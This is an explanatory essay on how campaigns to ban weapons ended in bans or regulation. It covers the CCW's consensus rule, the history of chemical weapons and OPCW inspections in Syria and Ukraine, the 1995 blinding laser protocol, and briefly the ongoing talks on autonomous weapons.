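# When campaigns to ban a technology turn into campaigns to manage it

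## What campaigns ask for and what they get

A campaign to ban a technology is an organised effort by governments, scientists, charities or ordinary citizens to outlaw something that people can already build or expect to build soon. Most of the well-documented cases concern weapons. In 1868 a group of states declared at St Petersburg that they would stop using small exploding projectiles. *Researching the International Weapons Law*, by the legal scholar Zagel, treats this as the first formal agreement to ban certain weapons in war. States have since written rules on other weapons, including poison gas, submarines, nuclear weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. Scientists and companies have faced similar demands over civilian technologies such as genetic engineering. Some of these campaigns ended in a ban and others in rules for the technology's use. People now disagree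 about whether to halt work on the most capable AI models or let it continue under conditions.

A ban forbids the use, possession or development of a technology outright. For example, the 1925 Geneva Protocol forbids the use of poison gas in war. Regulation permits the technology but limits who may use it, how, where or in what numbers. A 1980 rule, for instance, allows mines near a town only if there is a military target close by or if signs or fences warn civilians.

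### Demand, text and conduct

What campaigners demand, what the treaty or law says, and what states and firms go on to do can differ a good deal, though accounts of these campaigns often run them together. The three differed in the case of blinding lasers. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, describes the negotiations from inside the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war. The ICRC wanted a rule that began "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". States adopted a narrower rule in the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), which forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and exempts blindness that occurs as a side effect of other military lasers, such as range-finders.

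States then went further than the protocol required. The US Department of Defense stopped an Army programme for a rifle-mounted laser that could blind at up to a kilometre, although the protocol does not ban developing or making such a weapon. By 2022 no military had fielded blinding lasers, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a survey of arms control from ancient India to the present.

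More often, states agree to limits and then break them. In 1907 they agreed not to bomb undefended cities from the air, but they bombed them in the Second World War. Many armies ignored the 1980 rules on mines during a decade when the rules were in force, and by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. States have also held back without an agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union both did with neutron bombs. Scharre and Lamberth conclude from cases like these that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether it works, and they count arms control as successful only when states hold back in practice.

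States' conduct is a sensible measure of whether they showed restraint, but crediting a treaty with that restraint takes further evidence. A state that never wanted a weapon will look restrained whether or not it signed. The same survey suggests that many governments that renounced landmines after the Cold War may have felt they were giving up something they were not using anyway.

A campaign's demands can also be loose. Stop Killer Robots uses the web page for its *RevCon Press release Sat 21st* to ask visitors to sign a petition for "a treaty banning killer robots", and links there to its policy position, a call for "new international law to ensure human control over force". A treaty that permitted some autonomous weapons under human control could satisfy the policy position but disappoint many people who signed the petition.

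### Where in a technology's life a rule applies

Governments can restrict a technology's development, production, stockpiling, transfer or use. The 1925 Geneva Protocol covers only use, while the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention covers all five. Governments can also cap the numbers each party holds. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty capped the number and size of warships.

A ban on use alone leaves the weapon in the arsenal, where a government under pressure can reach for it. Scharre and Lamberth think that restraint over gas, submarines and the bombing of cities might have been easier if armed forces had not already had the weapons when the wars began. A ban on production removes that temptation, but each party then needs a way to verify what the others are building. In the talks on blinding lasers, ten states wanted to ban production. Four objected that such a ban would need verification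 measures and that there was no time to negotiate them. The resulting United Nations protocol forbids its parties to use or transfer the weapon but allows them to develop, make and keep it.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, forbids production, transfer and stockpiling but does not ban use. Docherty (2013) notes in *Ending Civilian Suffering* that this is presumably because the Geneva Protocol already did.

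Treaties also permit a technology for some users and settings and forbid it for others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five states as nuclear powers, denies the weapon to every other party and allows nuclear energy to all of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use riot-control agents on a crowd but forbids soldiers to use them against enemy troops. Some of the most absolute-sounding bans contain exceptions within the definition of the banned object. Parties to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions promise "never under any circumstances" to use cluster munitions, but the treaty's definition leaves out several weapons that scatter explosive charges.

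### Two principles of the law of war

Most weapons bans are based on one of two principles in the law of war (international humanitarian law), which governs how people fight once a war has begun.

The rule against unnecessary suffering protects soldiers by forbidding weapons that injure them more than is needed to put them out of action. The standard example is a bullet that leaves splinters of glass in the body. Surgeons cannot find the glass because it does not show up on an X-ray, and this gives the attacker no military advantage because the bullet has already put the soldier out of action.

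The principle is hard to apply outside such clean examples. Doswald-Beck found that many government officials readily accepted a duty to spare civilians but had difficulty with any limit on the harm done to soldiers in battle. States that opposed a rule on lasers argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, and the objection has force. Scharre and Lamberth, who regard the laser ban as a success, call its rationale strange for much the same reason. Experts at an ICRC meeting in April 1991 disagreed on whether existing law already made blinding by laser illegal, but the great majority favoured a specific treaty rule. Under a named prohibition, governments know what the others expect of them, instead of each judging its own weapons against a general principle.

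The rule of distinction protects civilians by requiring the parties to a conflict to tell them from soldiers when they attack, and it forbids attacks that don't make this distinction. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions put the rule into treaty form. Landmines violate it because they explode under whoever steps on them, including a farmer ten years after the war. Cluster munitions scatter bomblets over a wide area. In many common models, 5 to 15 percent or more of the bomblets fail to explode on landing and can still explode when someone picks them up.

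The two principles have tended to lead to different kinds of rule. If the objection is to the wound itself, limiting where or when the weapon is used does not answer it, and states that accept the objection have usually banned the weapon, as they did with undetectable fragments in 1980 and blinding lasers in 1995. Objections based on civilian deaths allow a government that wants to keep the weapon to reply that careful use will solve the problem. States accepted that argument for mines and incendiary weapons in 1980 and adopted rules about where and how armies could use them. They banned landmines and cluster munitions only after campaigners had persuaded enough governments that armies would not use them carefully.

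Strategy explains some bans better than either principle does. In Docherty's reading, the states that negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention mainly wanted to keep other countries from having chemical weapons, which the major powers themselves no longer needed.

### The CCW and its consensus rule

Several of these negotiations took place under a single treaty, the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its main text covers scope, ratification and amendment, while separate protocols cover particular weapons. The original 1980 protocols cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. Later protocols cover blinding lasers (1995) and unexploded munitions left behind after a war (2003). When a new weapon worries states, they can add a protocol without renegotiating the rest of the treaty.

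The CCW has 128 member countries, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and takes decisions by consensus. A text is adopted only if no participating state objects, so every state has a veto, including those that make and use the weapon under discussion. Under this rule, demands for bans have led to regulation instead more than once. During the 1970s some governments wanted absolute bans on landmines and incendiary weapons, but Docherty records that the major military powers used the consensus requirement to block them. The 1980 protocols only regulate both weapons. States returned to landmines at a conference in the mid-1990s, and forty of them had endorsed a complete ban by its end, but the major powers again used the consensus requirement to block it.

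The most recent example concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, passed a resolution urging the CCW's members to finish their discussions "with a view to future negotiations". The vote was 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, according to *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide for campaigners from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Eleven months later, at the CCW's review conference in Geneva, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

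Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed through the final night. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for such a treaty, so the judgments are partisan, but the account of the drafts is specific. By Thursday evening, someone had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft on screen was a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the verb and to the phrase about prohibitions. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the phrase was gone. ABC News likewise reported an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules.

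The consensus rule keeps the states that produce and use a weapon in the negotiations. If those states stay outside a ban, it may change little on the battlefield, and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, doubts that anyone could call such a ban successful. Requiring consensus does not always prevent a ban. In January 1995 the United States was the only country to oppose any protocol on blinding lasers, but it changed its policy that September, and the conference adopted the protocol in October. However, consensus cannot produce a text stronger than the most reluctant participant will accept. Campaigners who want more have to change that participant's mind or try to move the negotiations to a body with different members or voting rules.

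### Four paths

The campaigns have followed four paths. Some campaigners demanded a ban but got rules instead. In other cases, states wrote rules first and agreed to a ban later. Some campaigners got the ban they demanded. Some bans weakened after adoption because parties left the treaty, suspended it or broke it. A case may appear in the table more than once, since a ban can weaken however it came about. The civilian case in the table is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. Its campaigners demanded a moratorium, which they meant to be a temporary halt.

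| Path | Case | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Ban demanded, rules obtained | Submarines | Ban proposed 1899 and 1921–22; rules on use 1930 and 1936 |
| | Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty 1968; ban treaty 2017, without the nuclear-armed states |
| | Recombinant DNA | Moratorium 1974; guidelines 1976 |
| | Autonomous weapons (undecided) | CCW mandate 2026; target date 2028 |
| Rules first, ban later | Landmines | Rules 1980 and 1996; ban 1997 |
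| Ban demanded and obtained | Chemical weapons | Use 1925; development, production and possession 1993 |
| | Blinding lasers | Use and transfer 1995 |
| | Cluster munitions | 2008 |
| Ban obtained, later weakened | Chemical weapons | Ban on gas projectiles 1899; gas warfare 1915–18 |
| | Landmines | Five withdrawals and one suspension 2025–26 |
| | Cluster munitions | One withdrawal 2025 |

Some of these placements are open to argument. A treaty that bans nuclear weapons completely has been in force since January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so the older rules still govern those states. Chemical weapons could be grouped with landmines if a ban on use that leaves stockpiles alone is seen as only a kind of regulation. Several powers also accepted the 1925 protocol on condition that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. But the protocol forbids every party to use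 gas anywhere, which is more than the 1980 mine rules did. The label "weakened" also does not mean that a ban has ended. The International Human Rights Clinic lists Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland as having left the Mine Ban Treaty, but it also counts more than 55 million stockpiled mines that 94 parties have destroyed under it.

Legal scholars have proposed several predictors of which path a campaign will take, chiefly the weapon's military value. But a predictor is useful only if people can see it before the outcome. Governments did not fully grasp the horror of poison gas or nuclear weapons until armies had used them, and a new weapon's military value is often just as uncertain when states must decide on a preventive ban, one they agree before the weapon is in regular use.

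## Chemical weapons and the part played by retaliation and inspection

Governments banned chemical weapons in three steps. In 1899 they gave up gas-filled shells, in 1925 they gave up all use of gas in war, and in 1993 they gave up the weapons themselves and created an inspectorate to verify this. Armies broke the 1899 rule within sixteen years. The 1925 rule held between the main armies of the Second World War, largely because each could retaliate with gas, but it failed repeatedly where the victims could not. The 1993 convention removes the means to retaliate in kind and relies on inspection instead.

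### A ban on shells

The first rule came from a peace conference in The Hague. *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, reproduced by the ICRC, committed its parties to give up "projectiles the sole object of which" is to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". It did not cover gas released in any other way. A shell that also scattered metal fragments was arguably lawful, since spreading gas was not its sole object. The promise applied only between the parties, and it lapsed in any war that an outside state joined.

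The first chemical weapons used in the First World War were irritants. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, but the gas dispersed in the open air. Germany fired 3,000 shells of a chemical irritant at British troops in October, without effect, and 18,000 shells of tear gas at Russian positions in January 1915, but the cold turned the gas to liquid. On 22 April 1915, German soldiers near Ypres in Belgium opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of it towards the French and British lines. The cloud injured or killed about 6,000 French troops.

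France and Britain protested that Germany had broken international law. Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth call this technically correct but point out that Germany had already fired gas shells twice. Britain released chlorine from canisters at Loos a few months later, and both sides soon began firing gas from artillery and stopped pretending to comply. By the end of the war they had fired 66 million gas shells.

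A better-drafted declaration would probably not have stopped Germany from using gas. The gap in its wording gave Germany a legal defence, but Germany used gas for military reasons. By the spring of 1915 every army wanted a way out of the trenches, and none yet knew how little gas would help. Germany also feared that France would use gas first, and mistaken American newspaper reports of a French poison-gas shell may have strengthened that fear.

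### A promise not to strike first

The war did not immediately produce a stronger rule. *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (Arms Control Law, 2015) recounts that British forces used a new gas device against the Bolsheviks in Russia in 1919. In 1922 the five main victors signed a treaty that banned gas, but it never took effect because France did not ratify it.

The rule that lasted, the Geneva Protocol, came out of a League of Nations conference on the arms trade. The United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. France suggested banning its use instead, and Poland asked the conference to add bacteriological weapons, according to a treaty guide from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation. States signed the Protocol on 17 June 1925, and it entered into force in February 1928.

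The protocol did not restrict stockpiles and provided no means of verification. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and other powers kept a right to answer gas with gas through reservations, which are statements that limit what a state accepts when it joins a treaty. Some states extended theirs to cover gas attacks by an enemy's allies. NTI concludes that the reservations, together with the protocol's contract-like form, made it a no-first-use agreement.

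The reservations depended on the permission to stockpile, because a government that threatens to retaliate with gas has to keep some ready, along with the aircraft, guns and trained troops to deliver it. A ban on possession would have removed the threat that most governments were relying on to enforce the ban on use.

### How retaliation restrained armies

Reciprocity here means that each side holds back because it expects the other to answer a breach in kind. This works only if the victim has the weapon and can tell when the enemy has used it, and if the attacker would lose more from the reply than it would gain from the first strike. The threat of a reply does little to deter a first strike that would win the war.

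These conditions held between the major powers in the Second World War. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Their planners knew from the First World War that masks and protective clothing reduced its effect. If Germany invaded, Britain planned to use gas against occupied ports, where dockworkers would have no protection, but it preferred explosives for the landing beaches. Either side could expect a gas attack to provoke one in return and leave the military balance much as before.

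The simplicity of the rule against gas also helped, because both an army and its enemy could tell whether the army had broken it. There was no such clear line for bombing cities. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared retaliation, but that restraint ended after German aircraft hit central London by mistake at night and Britain retaliated. A few incidents with gas in Poland, perhaps accidental or unauthorised, did not set off a gas war.

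Restraint was much weaker where victims could not retaliate in kind. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, although both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. Japan used gas in small amounts against China, which had none. Egypt used gas in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s. Iraq used it on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s, beginning when Iran had no comparable arsenal.

Germany murdered prisoners with Zyklon B and carbon monoxide in the gas chambers of the Holocaust, but did not use poison gas against powers that could retaliate in kind. The Geneva Protocol covered methods of warfare, not the murder of prisoners, so the two are legally distinct. But the murders make it very hard to attribute the German leadership's restraint on the battlefield to moral objections to gas.

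In Syria's civil war, Bashar al-Assad's forces used gas against towns whose people had neither masks nor chemical weapons. Scharre and Lamberth say that Assad acted without fear of retribution, which is true of retribution in kind, though outside powers could threaten other penalties. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, while the United States was threatening air strikes over a sarin attack that August. The threat helped bring Syria into the treaty but did not stop later attacks.

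### Was it a taboo, or was gas just not useful?

Fear of retaliation does not explain why people came to see gas as different from shrapnel. People have condemned many new weapons, including the crossbow and the submarine, but militaries adopted most of them anyway. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that gas became an exception through its political history, and that neither its cruelty nor its military shortcomings were enough to explain the stigma.

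Price argues that the 1899 declaration mattered even though it failed. Delegates accepted it fairly easily because gas shells were still hypothetical, but it put gas in a category of its own before any army depended on it. After the First World War, supporters of the chemical industry and of the army's gas services sought funds and protection from foreign competitors by playing up how powerful gas was. This helped persuade the public that gas would wipe out cities. Governments also came to treat not using gas as a mark of a civilised state. That idea restrained them less when they fought people they did not regard as civilised, as Italy did in Ethiopia.

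The rival view is that states gave up gas because it had little military use. Gas killed an estimated 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1 percent of the war's dead, and it killed few troops who had protective gear. Scharre and Lamberth think the main difference between the two world wars was that by the second, states knew how little gas achieved, since a treaty against gas existed in both. They add that nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, but the states that own them have kept them because they are so effective.

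Low military value cannot be the whole explanation, though, and Scharre and Lamberth don't claim it is. Even the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. If usefulness were all that mattered, they write, far more states would use gas in battle. Attackers have often used gas on people without masks, and its much greater effect on them helps to explain why. But the retaliation account explains this pattern equally well, because people without masks have seldom had gas of their own.

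Isolating the taboo's effect requires a case where gas would have helped, the enemy could do little in return, and the attacker still refrained. The American campaign against Japan in 1945 comes close. US forces faced troops dug into caves and tunnels, Japan had little capacity left to retaliate, and the United States did not ratify the Geneva Protocol until 1975, yet it fought the island battles without gas. This is only moderate evidence for Price, because gas in the Pacific might have provoked gas attacks in Europe until Germany surrendered in May, and American planners did consider using gas in the invasion of Japan, which Japan's surrender made unnecessary.

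The behaviour of violators also supports Price to some extent. Germany in 1915 argued that it had kept to the letter of the declaration, and Assad's government denied its attacks. Neither openly claimed a right to use whatever weapon worked. A government might deny an attack simply to avoid punishment, but it only faces punishment because others regard gas as worse than the artillery it uses every day.

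The two explanations are difficult to separate because each reinforces the other. Price argued that dislike of gas had discouraged armies from preparing for it between the wars, which made it less useful to them in 1939. The powers then fought a total war almost without gas, which strengthened the belief that civilised states do not use it. The major powers probably gave up little by accepting the ban because gas had low military value, and the taboo helps to explain why they didn't go back to it once the memory of the trenches had faded.

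### Declarations, inspections and destruction

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It bans chemical weapons use even in retaliation and allows no reservations to its articles, so a state cannot join and keep a right to retaliate in kind, as Britain and France did under the Geneva Protocol. More than 190 states have joined.

Governments could not ban poisonous chemicals outright, because industry needs many of them. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. The convention therefore defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. The definition covers gas released from a canister as well as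 gas fired in a shell, which closes the gap of 1915.

The definition also covers poisons that nobody had in mind in 1993. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the agency in The Hague that carries out the convention, stated in its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

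Inspectors cannot directly observe what a chemical is meant for, so the convention relies on declarations that they can check. A new party must declare any chemical weapons and production plants within 30 days. It must also report on industrial plants that handle chemicals on three lists, called schedules. The first covers substances with few peaceful uses, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a party may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for research, medicine or protection. The other two cover chemicals with wider commercial uses. In routine inspections, OPCW inspectors visit the plants and compare the equipment, records and sometimes samples with what the government has declared. A chemical company can go on making a listed product as long as the findings match the declaration.

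A challenge inspection is meant for sites that a government has not declared. Any party can demand one anywhere on another party's territory. The suspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It can protect unrelated secrets but cannot lawfully refuse the inspection. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters majority. No party demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps partly because a government will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand in return.

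Inspectors monitor stockpiles most closely. They check the declared munitions against an inventory, seal the stores and watch the owner destroy the contents. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents between them. Russia, which had the most, finished destroying its stockpile in 2017. The United States destroyed its last munition, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, eleven years after the convention's final deadline. The OPCW had then verified the destruction of every declared stockpile.

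The Biological Weapons Convention, which also bans possession but has no inspectorate, gives some idea of what inspections add. The Soviet Union was building a large secret weapons programme when it signed. The comparison is imperfect, because germs are easier to hide than thousands of tonnes of nerve agent. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law writing for the Hoover Institution, makes a similar point about AI, that inspectors could count chemical stockpiles but algorithms leave few physical traces.

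### What inspectors missed in Syria

The figure for declared stocks depends on what governments choose to declare. Syria joined the convention weeks after sarin rockets killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW verified their destruction. But the agency also reported repeatedly that Syria's declaration was neither accurate nor complete. From 2014 it identified 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions. Assad's forces also continued to use gas.

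In 2018 the convention's parties set up a team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, but Assad's government never let it in. The team gained access in February 2025, two months after the regime fell. Its fifth report, published in January 2026, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The attack injured 35 people.

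With the new government's help, inspectors have begun to find what Assad hid. By March 2026 they had visited 20 of the more than 100 sites that may have been part of the programme, and had received more than 50,000 pages of documents. But when they reached a base near Aleppo in January to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders, Syrian officials told them the cylinders were gone. Someone had removed them on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard, although the OPCW had asked Syria to keep them in place.

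In the largest find, in May 2026, inspectors uncovered undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta (UN Geneva, 2026). Syria declared and destroyed 42 aerial bombs from the find, and the OPCW verified the destruction in August. It was the first destruction of declared chemical weapons that the OPCW had verified in the country since 2014, according to Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). In July, the convention's parties had restored Syria's voting rights, which they suspended in 2021.

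The inspectors had correctly doubted Syria's declaration for more than a decade. They could show that it was inconsistent, and the stocks they destroyed could no longer be used in attacks. But they could not search a country at war whose government was deceiving them, and they found the hidden bombs only after others had overthrown that government.

### Tear gas in Ukraine

The convention's exception for police use of tear gas and other riot control agents, whose effects wear off soon after exposure, has caused trouble in Ukraine. Scharre and Lamberth find it perverse that a government may gas its own rioting citizens but not enemy soldiers. There is a practical case for banning these agents in war, because soldiers under a cloud of gas cannot easily tell whether it is tear gas or something lethal, and may retaliate as if it were lethal. The armies of 1914 also started with irritants and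 were using chlorine within nine months.

The exception leaves a gap in verification because states must declare which riot control agents they hold but do not have to accept regular inspections of them. The OPCW's director-general acknowledged in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) that the organisation therefore cannot confirm that only the police use these agents.

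At Ukraine's request, the OPCW sent three missions to examine evidence from the front. Each time, two laboratories working separately found the tear gas CS in grenades and soil that Ukrainian investigators had collected. The missions identified the chemical but did not try to establish who had used it. The OPCW has a standing mandate to name perpetrators only in Syria, and its member states would have to approve one for any other country.

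Ukraine therefore ran its own investigation, with technical help from the OPCW. Its 79-page report, made public in November 2026, blames Russian troops for a CS attack in September 2024. The OPCW judged that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met OPCW standards (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine’s own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Russia's envoy dismissed the report, saying it rested on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. More than 30 governments and the European Union responded by calling for "the immediate cessation" of such attacks (Fenbert, 2026, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*).

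Some of the accusations go beyond tear gas. In May 2024 the US State Department accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that no police exception covers. Russia makes the same charge against Ukraine. Алешин (2026), in *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*, reported for the Russian state broadcaster that Russia had told the OPCW that Ukrainian forces used chloropicrin munitions on 6 January and 17 April 2026. The OPCW's three missions confirmed only the tear gas CS. Russia asked for a mission of its own in July 2025, and the two sides were still discussing the legal and technical terms the following March.

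## Blinding lasers and the narrow definition

The 1899 declaration on gas shells was a preventive ban, and armies broke it within sixteen years. The other well-known preventive ban on a weapon, the 1995 CCW protocol on blinding lasers, has held, though it covers less than its supporters wanted. States gave up weapons designed to blind people permanently but kept almost every other military use of lasers.

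*Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) explains that a laser can destroy sight in a fraction of a second because the eye focuses the beam onto the retina. Binoculars make the injury worse by gathering more light. Armies have used lasers since the mid-1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later to guide bombs and missiles. Many of these devices work at wavelengths that reach the retina, so they can blind people too. Negotiators therefore had to find a rule that would ban blinding weapons but still allow rangefinders.

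### From science fiction to an arms fair

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973 (Arkin 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). The states that wrote the CCW discussed many weapons in the 1970s but left lasers out of the three protocols they adopted in 1980. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states with an interest in the weapon opposed the idea, and Doswald-Beck recalls that most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. Governments ignored lasers in 1986 because the weapons seemed remote, although remoteness had made gas shells easier to ban in 1899.

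The ICRC therefore held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 to establish the facts. The experts first asked whether anyone was likely to manufacture the weapon on any scale and whether existing law already forbade its use. They then studied what lasers do to the eye and compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents argued that it was no worse. At the last meeting, which 37 officials from 22 countries attended, they returned to the legal question in light of these findings.

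Some of the experts' findings appealed to military self-interest. They estimated that rich countries would have the weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most, and the ICRC later told governments that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, says this reasoning helped convince armed forces that they would be safer if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did.

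The governments that agreed to hold a CCW review conference wanted it to deal with landmines, and only persistent pressure from Sweden left room for a new protocol. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol.

That spring the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia. The sales leaflet said the weapon would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to order its own laser rifle. Doswald-Beck thinks both developments helped the campaign, because ministries that had thought the weapon was a long way off could now see it on sale.

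### Why the United States changed its position

American military lawyers had concluded that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful. In January 1995 the US delegate, Michael Matheson, told other governments that the trouble a protocol would cause for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". In May Human Rights Watch published a report on ten American laser weapon programmes, many of them previously unknown to the public, and it soon found six more. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, about the issue.

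Some in the armed forces were also uneasy. The American commander in Somalia, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, had forbidden troops to use experimental lasers there to dazzle people. After a summer of argument inside the Pentagon, Perry announced on 1 September that the United States would prohibit lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and would support negotiations. Jan Lodal, a senior defence official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it.

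Lodal's explanation suggests that the United States was giving up something it did not need, but Arkin's account shows that parts of the armed forces wanted the weapon. By 1992 the Army, the Marine Corps and the special forces had drawn up requirements for small laser systems. In 1995 the Army awarded a $12 million contract for its first 20 laser rifles, in a programme it expected to cost $250 million. Perry's department cancelled the weapon that October. Its value was low enough for political leaders to overrule the people who wanted it, but they probably would not have done so without pressure from Congress and campaigners.

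### The bargain in Vienna

The draft that went to the Vienna conference contained two prohibitions. One forbade armies to use any laser to blind people permanently "as a method of warfare". The other forbade weapons designed mainly to blind. A soldier who deliberately shone a laser rangefinder into an enemy's eyes would break the first but not the second.

Germany and most other delegations wanted to keep a general rule against deliberate blinding. France accepted such a rule in principle but wanted to keep using lasers to detect enemy optical equipment. The United States and Britain feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face war crimes charges. Britain added that it would have to restrict its rangefinders, which would make its other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that delegates should worry about potential victims of blinding rather than potential war criminals.

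Germany then proposed banning orders to blind a person, which would have moved the blame from the soldier to the commander. China objected that this would not cover a soldier who blinded people on his own initiative. On the evening of 3 October, a few of the states most concerned settled the wording among themselves and presented it as the only version possible. Fifteen governments said they would have preferred a stricter text.

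The agreed text forbids the use of laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The ICRC had pressed for this phrase because France understood "specifically designed" to mean "exclusively designed", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The text reduced the general rule to a duty on governments to take "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid permanently blinding people with other lasers.

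| Laser | Position under the 1995 protocol |
|---|---|
| Weapon designed to blind the naked eye permanently | No use or transfer; development, production and possession allowed |
| Dazzler, which blinds temporarily | Allowed, with precautions |
| Rangefinder or target marker | Allowed, with precautions; accidental blinding is no breach |
| Laser aimed at cameras and other sensors | Allowed, with precautions |
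| Laser aimed at a person using binoculars | Disputed |
| Laser that burns through its target | Allowed unless its designers also meant it to blind |

Whether a laser counts as a dazzler or a blinding weapon depends on what its designers intended, because any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one. The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines a weapon by its purpose, but it has inspectors to check what governments declare.

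The dispute over binoculars arises because the ban covers only weapons designed to blind "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The protocol also exempts incidental blinding by lasers used against optical equipment. But a laser doesn't damage binoculars; it injures only the person looking through them. Campaigners in Vienna argued that this exemption left the weapon effectively unregulated. Doswald-Beck answers that the injury is direct and deliberate, not incidental.

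### A ban, or regulation under that name?

The protocol can be read as regulation because it lets militaries keep using lasers, subject to precautions, and even lets governments build and store the forbidden weapon. An army could develop a laser powerful enough to blind and describe it as an anti-sensor device. Within weeks of the vote, the US Army argued in a legal memorandum that states had meant to prohibit only the mass blinding of soldiers, so blinding individuals remained lawful. Peters treats the memorandum as a sign of how armed forces might try to get around the protocol. Perry rejected the memorandum's interpretation in May 1996.

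The protocol is arguably a ban because no party may use a blinding weapon anywhere, against anyone, whatever precautions it takes. The 1980 rules on mines did not go that far. Several governments stated in Vienna that they understood the protocol to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare, and the conference's final declaration recognised a need for "total prohibition" of the weapon. The United States also cancelled a laser rifle that its manufacturer described as a device for use against optical equipment, which the protocol's wording might have allowed. Norinco appeared to have withdrawn its product too.

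The protocol bans a small class of weapons and lightly regulates all other battlefield lasers. The ban had to be narrow because the conference worked by consensus and the United States would not accept limits on the lasers it relied on.

### What made a preventive ban possible

Everyone can imagine being blinded, and doctors could not repair a retina that a laser had destroyed. Critics have questioned whether this justifies a separate rule. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out that the law forbids a laser that blinds a soldier but permits one that burns the soldier to death. Just Security has also argued that advances in treating blindness could make the ban's assumptions obsolete. The protocol partly allows for this, since it defines permanent blindness as "irreversible and uncorrectable" loss of sight. If surgeons learned to repair laser injuries reliably,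 a weapon that caused them might no longer fall under the ban. The comparison with death by burning is harder to answer, but the inconsistency made agreement easier, because armies could give up blinding lasers and keep lasers that destroy things.

Armies also had a substitute in dazzlers, which can often stop a driver or spoil a gunner's aim without causing permanent harm. US forces later used them in Iraq.

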